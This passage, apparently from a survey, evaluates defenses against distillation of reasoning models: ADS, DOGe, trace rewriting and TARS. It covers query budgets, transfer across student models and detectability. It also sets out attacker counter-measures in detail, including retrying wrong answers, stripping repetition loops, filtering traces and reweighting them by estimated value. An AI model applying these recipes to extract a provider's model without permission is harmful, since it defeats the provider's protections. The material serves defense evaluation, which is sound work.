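Teacher accuracy usually measures only the final answer. Customers of a reasoning model may also want to see its reasoning, which a defense can ruin without lowering the teacher's accuracy.

This seems to have happened with trace rewriting. Ma and colleagues required rewritten traces to preserve both the correctness of the answer and the semantic quality of the whole response, but their main measure was answer accuracy. By that measure, their optimized rewriting did extremely well on GSM8K, raising the teacher's accuracy from 88.8% to 91.6% and lowering a Llama-3.2-3B student's from 57.7% to 8.6%. *The Distillation Game* describes the optimized GSM8K training data that Ma and colleagues had made public as of September 24, 2026. Across 5,231 pairs of original and rewritten traces, the median length dropped from 240 words to 2, or from 1,381 characters to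 27. Nearly 72% of the rewrites had five words or fewer.

Twenty-seven characters can hold a short equation and an answer, but hardly an explanation. If the students in the original experiment trained on this file, the defense that held one of them to 8.6% withheld nearly all the reasoning. The score is consistent with this reading, since Llama-3.2-3B reached only 3.4% in *The Distillation Game* when it trained on questions and final answers alone. This finding covers one file for one benchmark, and the rewrites for MATH may look different. But a provider willing to release only final answers doesn't need a model with 120 billion parameters to rewrite the reasoning.

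Counting words would have caught this case, but it can't be the only check, because Product-of-Experts sampling also shortens traces considerably while usually keeping every step of the solution. *The Distillation Game* therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score traces from 1 to 5 for how well a reader could check the reasoning. A trace gets a 1 if it has no checkable steps, a 3 if a reader can find the core steps but has to skip irrelevant material or take some steps on trust, and a 5 if every step is identifiable, relevant and checkable. The rubric does not reward or penalize length, and the judge was not told which defense, if any, had produced a trace. Product-of-Experts sampling produced more high-scoring traces than ADS on both GSM8K and MATH.

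To check the judge, the researchers collected human ratings of 30 traces, ten each from the undefended teacher, ADS and Product-of-Experts sampling, again without revealing the source. They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's κ, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. On this scale, 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and the result was 0.76. The judge's scores differed from the human ones by 0.40 points on average and were 0.13 points too high overall. This is reasonable support for the judge, but 30 traces are few, and agreement is easy to reach when some traces are clean and others just repeat one word. The result is weaker evidence that the judge can rank two mostly readable traces, which is the comparison that matters for a mild defense.

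A teacher's measured accuracy can also overstate how useful its responses are to customers. Many of these experiments use answer forcing, in which the evaluator adds a cue for the final answer after the model's text and lets it write a few more tokens. *The Distillation Game* allowed its teachers up to 32. This avoids marking a model wrong when it reasons well but runs out of tokens. However, a customer who receives an unfinished trace gets no benefit from an answer that appears only when an evaluator prompts for it. The gap between accuracy with and without answer forcing could be large for ADS. In a MATH experiment by Hartman and colleagues, 88% of ADS traces at λ = 0.11 reached the 2,048-token limit without finishing, compared with 51% of undefended traces. An evaluator should score the teacher on the response as the customer would receive it, and report any answer-forced score separately.

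### Whether an attacker can notice the defense

An attacker who notices that a provider has altered the text can change the student recipe or stop collecting the text. A defense that relies on the attacker wasting a training run, such as the style-switching method of Ngo and Chattopadhyay, then loses much of its value.

Hartman and colleagues measured how visible two defenses are. One was ADS. The other was their own method, TARS, which deletes up to k sentences from a finished trace and leaves the final answer in place. It chooses sentences with an unusually large influence on the rest of the reasoning, such as those that set out a plan or express doubt. These are some of their results on MMLU-Pro:

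| Defense | Teacher (%) | Relative perplexity | Word distance | Meaning distance | Judge (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 1.00 | n/a | n/a | 4.42 |
| ADS, λ = 0.08 | 33.8 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.89 |
| ADS, λ = 0.18 | 29.0 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 1.28 | 1.04 |
| TARS, k = 5 | 43.4 | 1.45 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 4.04 |
| TARS, k = 10 | 43.4 | 2.20 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 3.67 |
| TARS, k = 30 | 43.4 | 14.16 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 1.96 |

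Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, here Llama 3 8B, and the table gives it relative to undefended text. The two distances compare a defended trace with the undefended trace for the same question, one by word sequences and the other by a numerical representation of meaning. The judge, Qwen 3 8B, rated coherence, fluency and completeness, then gave the overall score shown here.

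Only some of these measures reflect what an attacker could notice. Computing either distance requires the undefended trace, which the attacker doesn't have. The distances also put ADS at a disadvantage, because it generates a new trace while TARS edits an existing one. Two ordinary responses to the same question would also differ, but the table doesn't report the distance between them.

Low perplexity doesn't mean that defended text is hard to detect, because repetitive text is easy to predict and so has low perplexity too. Hartman and colleagues count lower perplexity as less detectable, which would make ADS text less conspicuous than the teacher's normal output. Their own statistics for MATH contradict this. At λ = 0.11, 41% of the tokens in ADS traces belonged to back-to-back repetitions, and the longest run of a single token averaged 282, while undefended traces had almost no such repetition.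 An attacker would look for unusually high or low perplexity, and an evaluator should too.

The useful comparison of text quality is between defenses that give the same protection. At k = 5, a judge scored TARS close to undefended text, but its deletions also didn't lower the student's accuracy on MMLU-Pro. An edit too mild to hurt a student is, unsurprisingly, also hard to see. At k = 30, the judge rated TARS about as low as the mildest ADS setting.

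Hartman and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for making few edits. For deletions at fixed places, they prove that the KL divergence between the edited text and ordinary text of the same length is at most

k × m × log(1/γ),

where k is the number of separate deletions, m is the number of preceding tokens that influence each new token, and γ is the lowest probability that the teacher ever gives a token. (This γ is not the mixing weight of Product-of-Experts sampling.) If the choice of deletions depends on the text, as it does in TARS, the bound has a further term. A small bound would mean that no test could reliably tell the two kinds of text apart. For a real language model, though, m can run into the thousands and γ is tiny. With k = 10, m = 1,000 and γ = 0.000001, the bound is about 138,000, and even a bound of 10 would not rule out near-certain detection. The result makes it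 plausible that fewer edits are harder to notice, but it doesn't show that any particular number of edits is safe.

Detectability is worth reporting, but the main test should assume that the attacker knows about the defense, because attackers can find out. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* mentions that a leak of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, exposed two measures against distillation. An attacker who only suspects a defense can train one student on the raw text and another on a cleaned copy and see which does better.

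### Queries, prompts and the interface

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* proposes describing an attacker's access by a query budget Q, a data budget D, and an interface profile P. Q is the total number of times the attacker can call the teacher, D is the number of distinct prompts the attacker has (not the score D from the previous section), and P describes what the attacker can send and receive. The attacker's local work, such as cleaning text or training students, does not count toward either budget because the provider has no control over it.

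In the usual test, the attacker sends each prompt once, so Q equals D, though most papers don't state this assumption. The two need not be equal. Finding or writing a new prompt that draws out useful reasoning takes some effort, whereas repeating an old one only means paying for the query and perhaps accepting some added risk of getting caught. If Q is larger than D, the attacker can ask again when an answer is wrong, or collect several responses and keep the best. If Q is smaller than D, the attacker has to choose which prompts to send.

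P has three parts: inputs, processing and outputs. The inputs may include a system prompt, sampling settings or a multi-turn conversation as well as the prompt itself. The provider may filter, truncate or summarize the teacher's response before the attacker receives it. The outputs may be text alone, or text with token probabilities or the model's calls to other tools. An evaluator should copy the real interface as closely as possible. For example, if a provider summarizes traces after applying ADS, the attacker receives a kind of text that the published ADS experiments did not cover.

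### How many retries to allow

A large laboratory could afford a very large Q, so the evaluator needs a principle for choosing it. The evaluator could compare the cost of the queries with the cost of the attacker's next-best option, such as training a similar model without the teacher. This comparison is right in principle, but few evaluators will have the figures. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* also proposes a budget the evaluator can work out from the defense. A defense that makes the teacher less accurate forces honest users to retry, and the provider can hardly stop an attacker from making as many queries as honest users need. The matched-utility budget therefore gives the attacker as many queries as an honest user would need, on average, to get one correct answer to every prompt.

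If every try at a prompt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of tries is

1 × p + 2 × (1 − p)p + 3 × (1 − p)²p + … = 1/p.

If the teacher has a 70% chance of answering each prompt correctly, the attacker needs 1/0.7, or about 1.43, queries per correct answer on average. For the 5,231 GSM8K prompts in the paper's experiments, the attacker therefore gets about 7,470 queries.

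The phrase "on every prompt" matters here. Real teachers find some prompts easy and others nearly impossible, and the same average accuracy can then imply quite different budgets, as these invented cases show:

| Chance of success on each try | Average accuracy | Queries per prompt | Q for 5,231 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 on every prompt | 70% | 1.43 | 7,473 |
| 0.95 on half the prompts, 0.45 on the rest | 70% | 1.64 | 8,565 |
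| 0.78 on 90% of prompts, 0 on the rest, counting only solved prompts | 70% | 1.29 | 6,726 |
| The same, with users giving up after 16 tries | 70% | 2.76 | 14,423 |

An evaluator should therefore sample each prompt repeatedly instead of dividing 1 by the teacher's overall accuracy. The researchers sampled each prompt up to 16 times and averaged only over the prompts the teacher solved within those tries, which were more than 90% of them at the settings they consider usable. As the third row suggests, leaving out the hardest prompts makes the estimate too low, and the researchers acknowledge that the true budget is larger.

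One objection to a matched-utility budget is that it assumes honest users can recognize a wrong answer, when many ask the teacher because they can't. Those users will act on the wrong answer, so the defense harms them more than the number of retries suggests. The attacker also needs a way to recognize wrong answers. GSM8K includes the correct ones, but a collection of open-ended requests does not. Finally, a provider might notice an account that keeps repeating thousands of math problems, but would not notice an honest user's occasional retry. The matched-utility budget is still a better default than Q = D, which assumes that the attacker never retries after a wrong answer.

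### How ADS fared with more queries and wider access

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* used the same models as the original ADS experiment. It tested five defense strengths, from λ = 0.0553 to λ = 0.107, all within the range where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy. D stayed at 5,231 while Q ranged from D to 4D. The attacker retried a prompt up to twice if the answer was wrong, and deleted repeated passages from all the collected traces before training.

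With a query budget of Q = D, retrying made little difference. But at the three weakest settings, a budget of 2D or more almost restored the student to the accuracy it would have reached with ordinary temperature sampling. 2D is only about 10,500 queries, whereas the smallest campaign Anthropic described in February involved more than 150,000 exchanges. At the stronger settings within the usable range, the matched-utility budget also gave nearly complete recovery, although the researchers interpolated this result from the budgets they had tested and didn't train students at exactly those values. When they used temperature sampling in place of ADS, the extra queries had almost no effect, so the improvement came from undoing the defense and not simply from having more queries.

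When a provider raises λ, each trace gets worse, but honest users also retry more often, which justifies giving the attacker a larger query budget. The extra queries did stop helping the attacker, but at values of λ well above the usable range. At λ = 0.182, the teacher solved only 67% of the prompts within 16 tries, which would drive away most customers.

Hartman and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind on MATH with a different student, Gemma 3 1B. Their attacker queried the teacher four times per problem and kept the longest correct response. Against ADS at λ = 0.11, this raised the share of traces with correct answers from 37% to 72% and the student's answer-forced accuracy from 7.9% to 11.0%. Against TARS with k = 10, the share of correct traces rose from 56% to 69%, but the student's accuracy stayed at 11.9% after rounding. This difference makes sense because ADS damages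 the reasoning and the answer together, so a correct answer is a sign of a cleaner trace. TARS removes sentences from every response and never changes the answer, so a correct response has lost just as much as an incorrect one. The student trained on TARS text still scored slightly higher than the one trained on ADS text, so this result doesn't make TARS the better defense. Each student in this comparison came from a single training run.

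The last ADS experiment in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* changed one component of P by giving the attacker an additional input channel, a kind that some commercial interfaces offer and others have withdrawn. This raised the student's accuracy by about 5 points at every query budget. At the larger budgets, it nearly restored its accuracy across the whole usable range, including the two strongest settings. ADS can change the teacher's choice of token most when several tokens are about equally likely, and the extra channel made such cases rarer. The researchers expect any other input with that effect to weaken ADS similarly. A provider who tests a defense on a plain text interface and later adds a feature for customers would have to run the test again, even if the defense hasn't changed.

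## Changing the student's model family, size and starting ability

The attacker chooses which model to train on the teacher's text, and the defender can't control that choice and usually never learns what it was. ADS, DOGe and trace rewriting all use proxy students to decide how to alter the text, so their success depends on whether text that harms the proxy also harms the attacker's model. Defenses without a proxy avoid that problem, but they can still affect one student much more than another.

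### Why harm to a proxy might carry over

ADS scores each token by the inner product of two of the proxy's gradients. When the attacker trains the real student, the result depends on that student's own versions of these gradients.

The harm to the student depends on how closely it matches the proxy. Suppose each model has only two weights, and training on the defended text moves both models' weights by 0.1 in the direction (1, 0), which raises the proxy's loss fastest. For a small step, the change in a model's loss is the inner product of the step and the loss gradient. If both gradients have length 1, the student's loss therefore changes by 0.1 times the cosine of the angle between its gradient and the proxy's.

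| Student's loss gradient | Cosine with proxy's gradient | Change in proxy's loss | Change in student's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | +0.10 | +0.08 |
| (0, 1) | 0.0 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | +0.10 | −0.06 |

The defense looks equally good on the proxy in every row. In the third row it has no effect on the student, and in the fourth the defended text makes the student better at the task.

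Real models don't share a set of weights. Savani and colleagues note that even the teacher and the student may have different parameter spaces, and nobody can take the angle between a gradient in a Qwen model and one in a Llama model. But each model's inner product is a single number per token, and an evaluator can compare those numbers. Call them Δ_P for the proxy and Δ_S for the student. When λ is small, making each token more likely in proportion to exp(λΔ_P) changes the student's average harm per token by about

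λ × Cov(Δ_P, Δ_S),

where the covariance is over the tokens the teacher might write next. The defense therefore needs the two models to agree about which tokens are harmful, and they can do so without having similar weights.

Different tokenizers weaken this agreement. The proxy scores the teacher's tokens, but the attacker receives text, which the student's tokenizer may split differently. The harm carries over only if it comes from the words and not from how the proxy's vocabulary divides them. Needing a shared vocabulary also limits the choice of proxy. With the usual teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the natural proxies are other Qwen models, so the defender tunes the defense on the teacher's own family and has to hope that it works on other families. When Ngo and Chattopadhyay reproduced ADS with a Gemma teacher, they used a Qwen proxy. This requires matching the two vocabularies,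 and the result depends on how well they are matched.

The calculation also describes only one small step from the starting weights. With about 5,200 GSM8K problems, a batch size of 32 and four passes over the data, the student takes roughly 650 steps, and its gradients change along the way. A student with more capacity may fit odd text more exactly, or may learn the sound and odd parts separately, and the formula can't be used to predict which. The formula is least useful for a student that has already mastered the task, because the gradient is close to zero near a minimum of the loss, and so is the first-order harm. Training can still damage such a student by moving it far from weights that worked, but Δ_P doesn't estimate that damage.

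### Which students researchers have tried

The table below gives GSM8K accuracy in percent. Where there are two numbers, the first is after training on undefended text and the second is after training on defended text.

| Student | Type | Same family as a proxy? | ADS | DOGe | Trace rewriting | Answer-then-Edit | Stylistic corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Base | No | 35.1 → 12.0 | 35.1 → 32.3 | 30.1 → 5.9 | 35.1 → 5.0 | – |
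| Gemma-3-1B | Instruction-tuned | No | 46.2 → 19.3 | 46.2 → 43.8 | – | 46.2 → 14.7 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Base | Yes | 74.2 → 38.9 | 74.2 → 72.8 | 74.9 → 13.6 | 74.2 → 11.2 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Base | No | 66.3 → 28.4 | 66.3 → 61.9 | 57.7 → 8.6 | 66.3 → 19.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Base | No proxy | – | – | – | – | 9–11% lower |
| Phi-4-mini (about 4B) | Instruction-tuned | No proxy | – | – | – | – | 9–11% lower |
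| Qwen3-4B | Instruction-tuned | Yes | – | – | Lower | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | No proxy | – | – | – | – | 9–11% lower |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | No | – | – | Lower | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | Instruction-tuned | No proxy | – | – | – | – | 6–7% lower |
| *Teacher* | | | 90.7 → 71.7 | 90.7 → 91.8 | 88.8 → 91.6 | 90.7 → 90.7 | Small loss |

The columns for ADS and DOGe come from *Answer-then-Edit*, which tested both alongside its own method on the same four students. Their scores are therefore easier to compare than scores from separate papers. The proxies in those runs were presumably Qwen models, given the teacher. *Answer-then-Edit*'s own method uses no proxy. A small model reduces each finished trace to its main steps, a program merges some of them, and the teacher writes up the result in dense, formal prose. The trace-rewriting scores come from Ma and colleagues,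 who reported the results for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in a chart. The last column comes from Ngo and Chattopadhyay, who used a Gemma teacher with 12 billion parameters.

An attacker can choose the student, so the relevant result in each column is the highest defended score. Against ADS, the best of the four shared students is Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 38.9%. Against Answer-then-Edit, the best is Llama-3.2-3B, with 19.0%, even though Qwen2.5-1.5B was the better student on undefended text. Testing Answer-then-Edit with only Qwen2.5-1.5B would have put the attacker's score at 11.2%.

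The original ADS experiment used Llama-3.2-3B as its only student. So did the ADS experiments in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* and the main ones in *The Distillation Game*, the two leading critiques of ADS. Using the same student makes the papers comparable, but it leaves the critiques as narrow as the original. This matters less for a critique, since an attacker needs only one good student to succeed, but it still limits what the critiques show about student size. For example, the near-complete recovery after extra queries might be smaller or larger with another student.

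### Transfer to another family

ADS clearly harms students outside the proxy's family. In the *Answer-then-Edit* runs, the two Llama students lost 57% and 66% of their undefended scores, and the Gemma student lost 58%. The Qwen student, which is from the proxy's family, lost 48%, but it should have lost the most if a close relationship to the proxy made much difference.

This doesn't establish that the proxy's gradient carries over to other students, though. The teacher's accuracy dropped by 19 points in these runs, and wrong answers and broken reasoning would harm a student from any family. Savani and colleagues controlled for this by shuffling the ADS scores among the tokens, but only with one student. Repeating the control with each student would show how much of the harm depends on the proxy. If shuffled scores hurt a Gemma student as much as the real ones at the same teacher accuracy,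 the proxy contributes nothing against that student.

In DOGe, Li and colleagues present a theorem that students will do worse, but it assumes that text which is hard for the proxies to learn from is also hard for unseen students. An evaluator has to test this assumption. They also compared using one proxy with using two, found differences of less than one percentage point, and concluded that one is enough. Both proxies were Qwen3 models, with 4 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the only student in the comparison was Llama-3.2-1B. The result suggests that a second proxy from the same family adds little, but it leaves open whether one from a different family would help.

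The reported effect of DOGe also varies widely between papers. Li and colleagues found that a Gemma-3-1B student lost 22.7 points on GSM8K, while *Answer-then-Edit* reports a loss of 2.4 points with the same teacher and student. The student recipes differed, and the unclear baseline in Li and colleagues' results may account for some of the gap. Their result for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH, a loss of 20.8 points, is harder to explain. Both *Answer-then-Edit* and Ma and colleagues put this student at only about 8% after training on the same teacher's undefended text. A student at 8% can't lose 20 points, so the papers must have measured accuracy differently or used different baselines. Until this is resolved, it is unclear how well DOGe defends against small students.

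Defenses without a proxy rely on something that most students need. TARS, which deletes influential sentences, assumes that the sentences that matter to the teacher also matter to the student. Hartman and colleagues checked this by having the teacher and Llama-3.2-3B read 128 of the teacher's traces and ranking the sentences by how much attention each model paid to them later in the trace. On MATH, the rank correlation between the two models was 0.70 before distillation and 0.78 after it. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it rose from 0.67 to 0.71. The two models come from different families, so their fairly good agreement before distillation is encouraging for the defense. But attention is only indirect evidence about learning, and the models agreed less on the most important sentences. Their top five on MATH had an average overlap of 0.33 before distillation and 0.41 after, where 1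 would mean identical lists.

A defense designed without a proxy can still affect some students more than others. Ngo and Chattopadhyay tested each of their four styles separately. On GSM8K, the irrelevant digression was the most damaging overall and cut Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by up to 32%. On MATH-500, the false start was the most damaging for most students, but the informal scratchpad was the most damaging for Llama-3.1-8B. A provider that tuned the mixture of styles on one of these models would have chosen a poor mixture for another.

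The effect of an individual step in a defense can also depend on the student. When *Answer-then-Edit* added a step that merges skeleton steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 29.0% to 11.2% on GSM8K, while Llama-3.2-3B fell only from 24.5% to 19.0%. On MMLU-Pro, merging hurt the Llama student more. Someone who tested only one student could conclude either that merging is worth including or that it isn't.

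### Transfer to a larger student

The effect of size is hard to separate from the effects of family and training, since Qwen2.5-1.5B beats the larger Llama-3.2-3B on undefended text. The cleanest comparison in the table, between Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, shows no consistent trend. On GSM8K, the larger model lost a smaller share of its score under ADS (57% against 66%) and Answer-then-Edit (71% against 86%), but a slightly larger share under trace rewriting (85% against 80%). On MMLU-Pro, the larger model lost the larger share under both ADS and Answer-then-Edit. Under ADS it lost 36% and the smaller model lost 18%, partly because the smaller model's score was already near chance and could not fall much further.

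There is less evidence for students with 8 billion parameters. Under stylistic corruption, Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score fell about as much as those of two models half its size, while Qwen3-8B's fell less. Ngo and Chattopadhyay also tested ADS and DOGe on Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-8B, after removing responses that repeated endlessly or had no final answer. They found effects comparable to those of their own method, so ADS was much weaker here than against the small students in the table. But the teacher, the proxy and the treatment of the text also differed, so student size may not be the reason.

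The gap between teacher and student may matter as much as the student's size. Ma and colleagues replaced their 7-billion-parameter teacher with gpt-oss-120b and kept Llama-3.2-3B as the student. When trained on undefended text, the student scored slightly lower with the larger teacher, at 54.5% instead of 57.7%. But its score on defended text more than doubled, from 8.6% to 19.9%, even though the same model did the rewriting. Results from a small teacher may therefore not apply to a provider with a very large one.

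Nearly all of these students have between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The largest exception is the 32-billion-parameter student that Ding and colleagues used to test PART. The laboratories that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude have released models with hundreds of billions of parameters. There is no clear trend across the eightfold range, so it is a poor basis for predicting what happens to a student 50 or 100 times larger than the largest one in the table.

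If a defense removes the reasoning, a larger student can't recover it from the text, although it may be able to work out the missing steps itself. If a defense relies on a small proxy's gradients, there is no particular reason to expect the same tokens to harm a very large model's training. The tests do support conclusions about attackers who train small models, so they could be useful to a provider worried mainly about those attackers.

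### A student that is already capable

Ma and colleagues report that stronger students lose more accuracy when trained on rewritten text, and suggest that capable models are better at learning the corrupted reasoning. Their GSM8K scores fit a simpler explanation, which is that stronger students start higher and all students end with similarly low scores. The three students scored 30.1%, 57.7% and 74.9% after training on undefended text, and all scored between 5.9% and 13.6% after training on rewritten text. As a share of the undefended score, the losses were 80%, 85% and 82%, which show little trend. On MATH the shares rise from 35% to 47% to 69%, so the claim may hold there.

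The floor is probably the score a student gets after training on text without reasoning. Ma and colleagues also trained the same students on final answers alone, and those students scored between 4.2% and 6.1% on GSM8K, not far below the scores on rewritten traces. The rewrites in the training file they released are very short, which fits this explanation. The results in *Answer-then-Edit* are more puzzling. Its printed example of an edited GSM8K trace still contains every calculation in order, and a student trained on many such traces ought to score well above 5% to 19%. Either the example is unusual, or the training text lacked the part that contains the reasoning.

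Ngo and Chattopadhyay found the opposite pattern. Their strongest student, Qwen3-8B, lost the least. This makes sense if the student already knew how to solve the problems. Their defense changes the style of the reasoning and adds detours, but usually leaves a correct solution in the text, so a capable student has less to unlearn.

Neither paper reports the student's score before any training, which is the number an attacker would care about most. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the attacker would do better to discard the defended text, or whether the student could have gained anything from the teacher.

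*Answer-then-Edit* gives no starting scores for its four students, so its table doesn't show which of them distillation made worse. Savani and colleagues did see Llama-3.2-3B score lower after distillation than before. But Llama-3.2-3B is a base model, which has not learned to follow instructions, and its starting score depends heavily on how the evaluator extracts an answer. In *The Distillation Game*, it started with a near-zero score on GSM8K, so no defense could push it meaningfully lower.

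The result most relevant to a capable student comes from Li and colleagues, who report that Gemma-3-1B's score fell 39 points on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. They describe the student as about five times worse than the original, which implies a fall from roughly 49% to 10%. If the original is the untrained model, an attacker who tested both would discard the distilled student.

A score of 10% is also suspiciously low, because guessing among the test's five options would give 20%. In *Answer-then-Edit*, Gemma-3-1B similarly scored 4.5% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give about 10%. Scores this low suggest that the student often failed to name a valid option. It may have lost the ability to answer in the expected format more than the underlying knowledge, and an attacker could probably restore the format easily. Evaluators should therefore count invalid answers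 separately from wrong ones.

A good way to isolate starting ability is to train the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model, which share a family, size and tokenizer. Llama-3.1-8B would be a suitable choice. Ngo and Chattopadhyay used the base version and Ma and colleagues the instruction-tuned one, but their teachers and defenses also differed, so comparing their results doesn't isolate starting ability. The problems also need to be hard enough for the more capable version to gain from undefended text. When Hartman and colleagues paired a stronger student, Qwen3-1.7B, with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma teacher, they switched to DeepMath, a collection of harder math problems.

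## Filtering, cleaning and reweighting the collected text

An attacker who has picked a student can discard bad traces from the collected text, cut the damaged parts out of others, or give some traces more weight in training. None of this requires another query, so the provider can neither see nor prevent it. The table lists the main treatments, roughly from least to most effort.

| Treatment | What the attacker needs besides the text |
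|---|---|
| Drop traces that break a simple rule | A short program |
| Drop traces with high perplexity | One pass of a base model over every trace |
| Keep only traces with correct answers | An answer key or an automatic checker |
| Delete damaged passages within a trace | A short program, or a second model to mark bad tokens |
| Weight traces by estimated usefulness | A validation set for the target task, and extra computation throughout training |

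### Dropping whole traces

*The Distillation Game* tested two filtering rules that an attacker might think of after a glance at the text. The attacker dropped every trace that contained characters from an unexpected script or repeated one token more than eight times in a row, and trained a passive student on the rest. On GSM8K, this raised the student's accuracy by 2.6 points against ADS and 5.5 points against Product-of-Experts sampling. The same rules removed only one trace from the undefended text, so they rarely discard undamaged reasoning.

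*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* tested a perplexity filter. The attacker scored all the traces with the student's own base model and discarded the 20% with the highest perplexity. The filter affected CALA, the defense the paper proposes, quite differently from ADS. Each row below compares the two defenses at nearly equal teacher accuracy on GSM8K, and the arrows show student accuracy before and after filtering.

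| Teacher, CALA / ADS (%) | Student trained on CALA text (%) | Student trained on ADS text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 89.7 / 89.7 | 55.5 → 56.4 | 61.0 → 59.6 |
| 83.5 / 84.0 | 50.8 → 54.0 | 55.7 → 56.7 |
| 79.2 / 78.9 | 47.3 → 51.8 | 50.4 → 50.0 |
| 65.1 / 64.8 | 34.2 → 44.6 | 38.6 → 41.3 |

Each score comes from a single training run, and for scores near 50% the choice of test questions alone gives a standard error of about 1.4 points, so only the larger gains against CALA are meaningful. A plausible reason for the filter's weak effect on ADS is that repetition lowers perplexity, so the filter will tend to keep the traces that ADS has damaged most. Discarding a fixed 20% of traces is also a poor choice at mild settings, where many of the discarded traces must be good.

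Filtering also changed which defense looked better. CALA held the student to a lower score than ADS at all four settings without filtering, but ADS did better at the two strongest settings once the student filtered the text. The gap at the third setting is within noise, but an evaluator who tested only a student that doesn't filter would have missed that the ranking might depend on filtering.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* found that keeping just the traces with correct answers helped only marginally against ADS. A trace can reach the correct answer through unsound reasoning, and under ADS it can continue with a page of nonsense after the answer. The filter also requires an answer key, which the attacker has for GSM8K but may not have for open-ended responses.

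### Deleting the damage inside a trace

ADS tends to insert an irrelevant token at a natural break in the text, such as the start of the trace or of a new paragraph. If the model repeats that token, each copy makes another more likely, and the loop often runs until the response reaches its maximum length. Hartman and colleagues counted about 600 repeated tokens in the average ADS trace and judged about 59% of the text to have no meaningful content. A student trained on such traces spends much of its training on loops and may well learn to produce them.

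Loops are easy to remove automatically. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* used a program that collapses long runs of one character, consecutive identical lines and repeated phrases of up to six tokens. The program makes three passes over each trace and uses no information about the defense. As mentioned earlier, this cleaning raised the student above its undistilled accuracy throughout the usable range of ADS. It needed no extra queries, and retrying wrong answers within the same query budget added little further benefit. Without the cleaning, an attacker facing the stronger settings would have had good reason to discard the text.

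One published trace shows why the method works. In it, the model correctly calculates in a few short steps that a man spends 72 minutes a day on his dog, then repeats the same emoticon for many lines. The program removes nearly all of the emoticons and leaves the solution intact.

More elaborate cleaning had mixed results. When GPT-4o mini marked further tokens for deletion, the student lost roughly one point of accuracy for every point the teacher lost, compared with about two for untreated ADS text. GPT-4o mini could only delete tokens, so the attacker benefited from a stronger model's judgment about what was junk without training the student on that model's reasoning.

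As an earlier section mentioned, deleting improbable tokens made things worse, and another published example suggests why. In a problem about tennis balls, the deletion removed ordinary words such as "Therefore" but kept much of a digression about a warm winter in Wisconsin. The digression is irrelevant but mostly fluent, so a token-by-token test would flag little of it.

The researchers also tried inserting self-talk such as "hmm" and "wait", which reverses one of the PART defense's edits. This added little to the benefit of removing repetitions. However, they tested it on ADS text, which still had its self-talk, so the result doesn't show whether inserting it would work against PART.

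Hartman and colleagues got clearly better students from ADS text by combining repeated queries with a repetition filter. TARS removes reasoning, so it leaves no junk for a filter to delete. Repeated queries alone mostly failed to help against TARS, and in some cases they harmed the student further.

### The distillation game

A filter either keeps a trace or drops it, whereas reweighting can keep a trace but reduce its effect on the student. *The Distillation Game*, which appeared in May 2026 and was revised in October, derives the weights from the contest introduced earlier, in which the teacher may depart from its normal output by at most ε and the student may then reweight what it receives by at most ρ. The teacher tries to minimize the average value v of the reweighted responses, and the student tries to maximize it. The KL divergence that limits the student becomes infinite if the student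 puts any weight on a response that the teacher would never release, so the student can change the weights of released responses but can't add new ones.

A short calculation gives the student's best response. For a single prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the teacher releases response y, and let q(y) be the probability that the student gives y after reweighting.

1. The student maximizes the average value Σ q(y) v(y), subject to Σ q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)] ≤ ρ.
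2. The limit can be replaced by a price for departing from the released text. The student then maximizes Σ q(y) v(y) − (1/η) Σ q(y) log[q(y)/p(y)]. A larger η means a lower price.
3. At the maximum, the student can't gain by moving a little probability from one response to another. The derivative v(y) − (1/η)(log[q(y)/p(y)] + 1) must therefore be the same for every response that can occur.
4. Rearranging gives log[q(y)/p(y)] = η v(y) + constant, and therefore

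q(y) ∝ p(y) exp(η v(y)).

The objective is concave, so this is the maximum. If the limit binds, η is the value that uses up ρ exactly. The attacker doesn't need to know p, because responses already appear in the collected text about as often as they would under p. The attacker only needs to weight each one in proportion to exp(η v).

Reversing the sign in the same calculation gives the teacher's best response to a fixed value function v. The teacher should release text y with probability proportional to p_normal(y) exp(−λ v(y)). ADS approximates this rule when v comes from a proxy student's gradients. If v is instead the log-probability under the teacher minus the log-probability under the proxy, the rule reduces to Product-of-Experts sampling, with λ as the mixing weight γ.

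Both defenses therefore aim to lower the average value of the text, which is the right target against a passive student. A teacher that expects reweighting should instead minimize the average over prompts of log Σ p_released(y) exp(η v(y)). As η grows, the most valuable responses dominate that sum, so a defense that ruins many traces but leaves the rest untouched does badly by this standard. The paper proves that an optimal teacher exists for the full game, but neither defense it tests is optimal for that game.

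### Estimating the value of a trace

The theory works with any v, but an attacker has to compute one. The paper uses the same kind of estimate as ADS, but for a whole trace and with the opposite sign. The value is the rate at which a small fine-tuning step on the trace would lower the student's loss L on a validation set:

v(x, y) = −⟨∇L, ∇ log P_student(y | x)⟩.

The attacker can estimate this value more accurately than the defender because the attacker computes it on the student itself and recomputes it at every training step. The defender has to use a proxy and finish before the real student exists.

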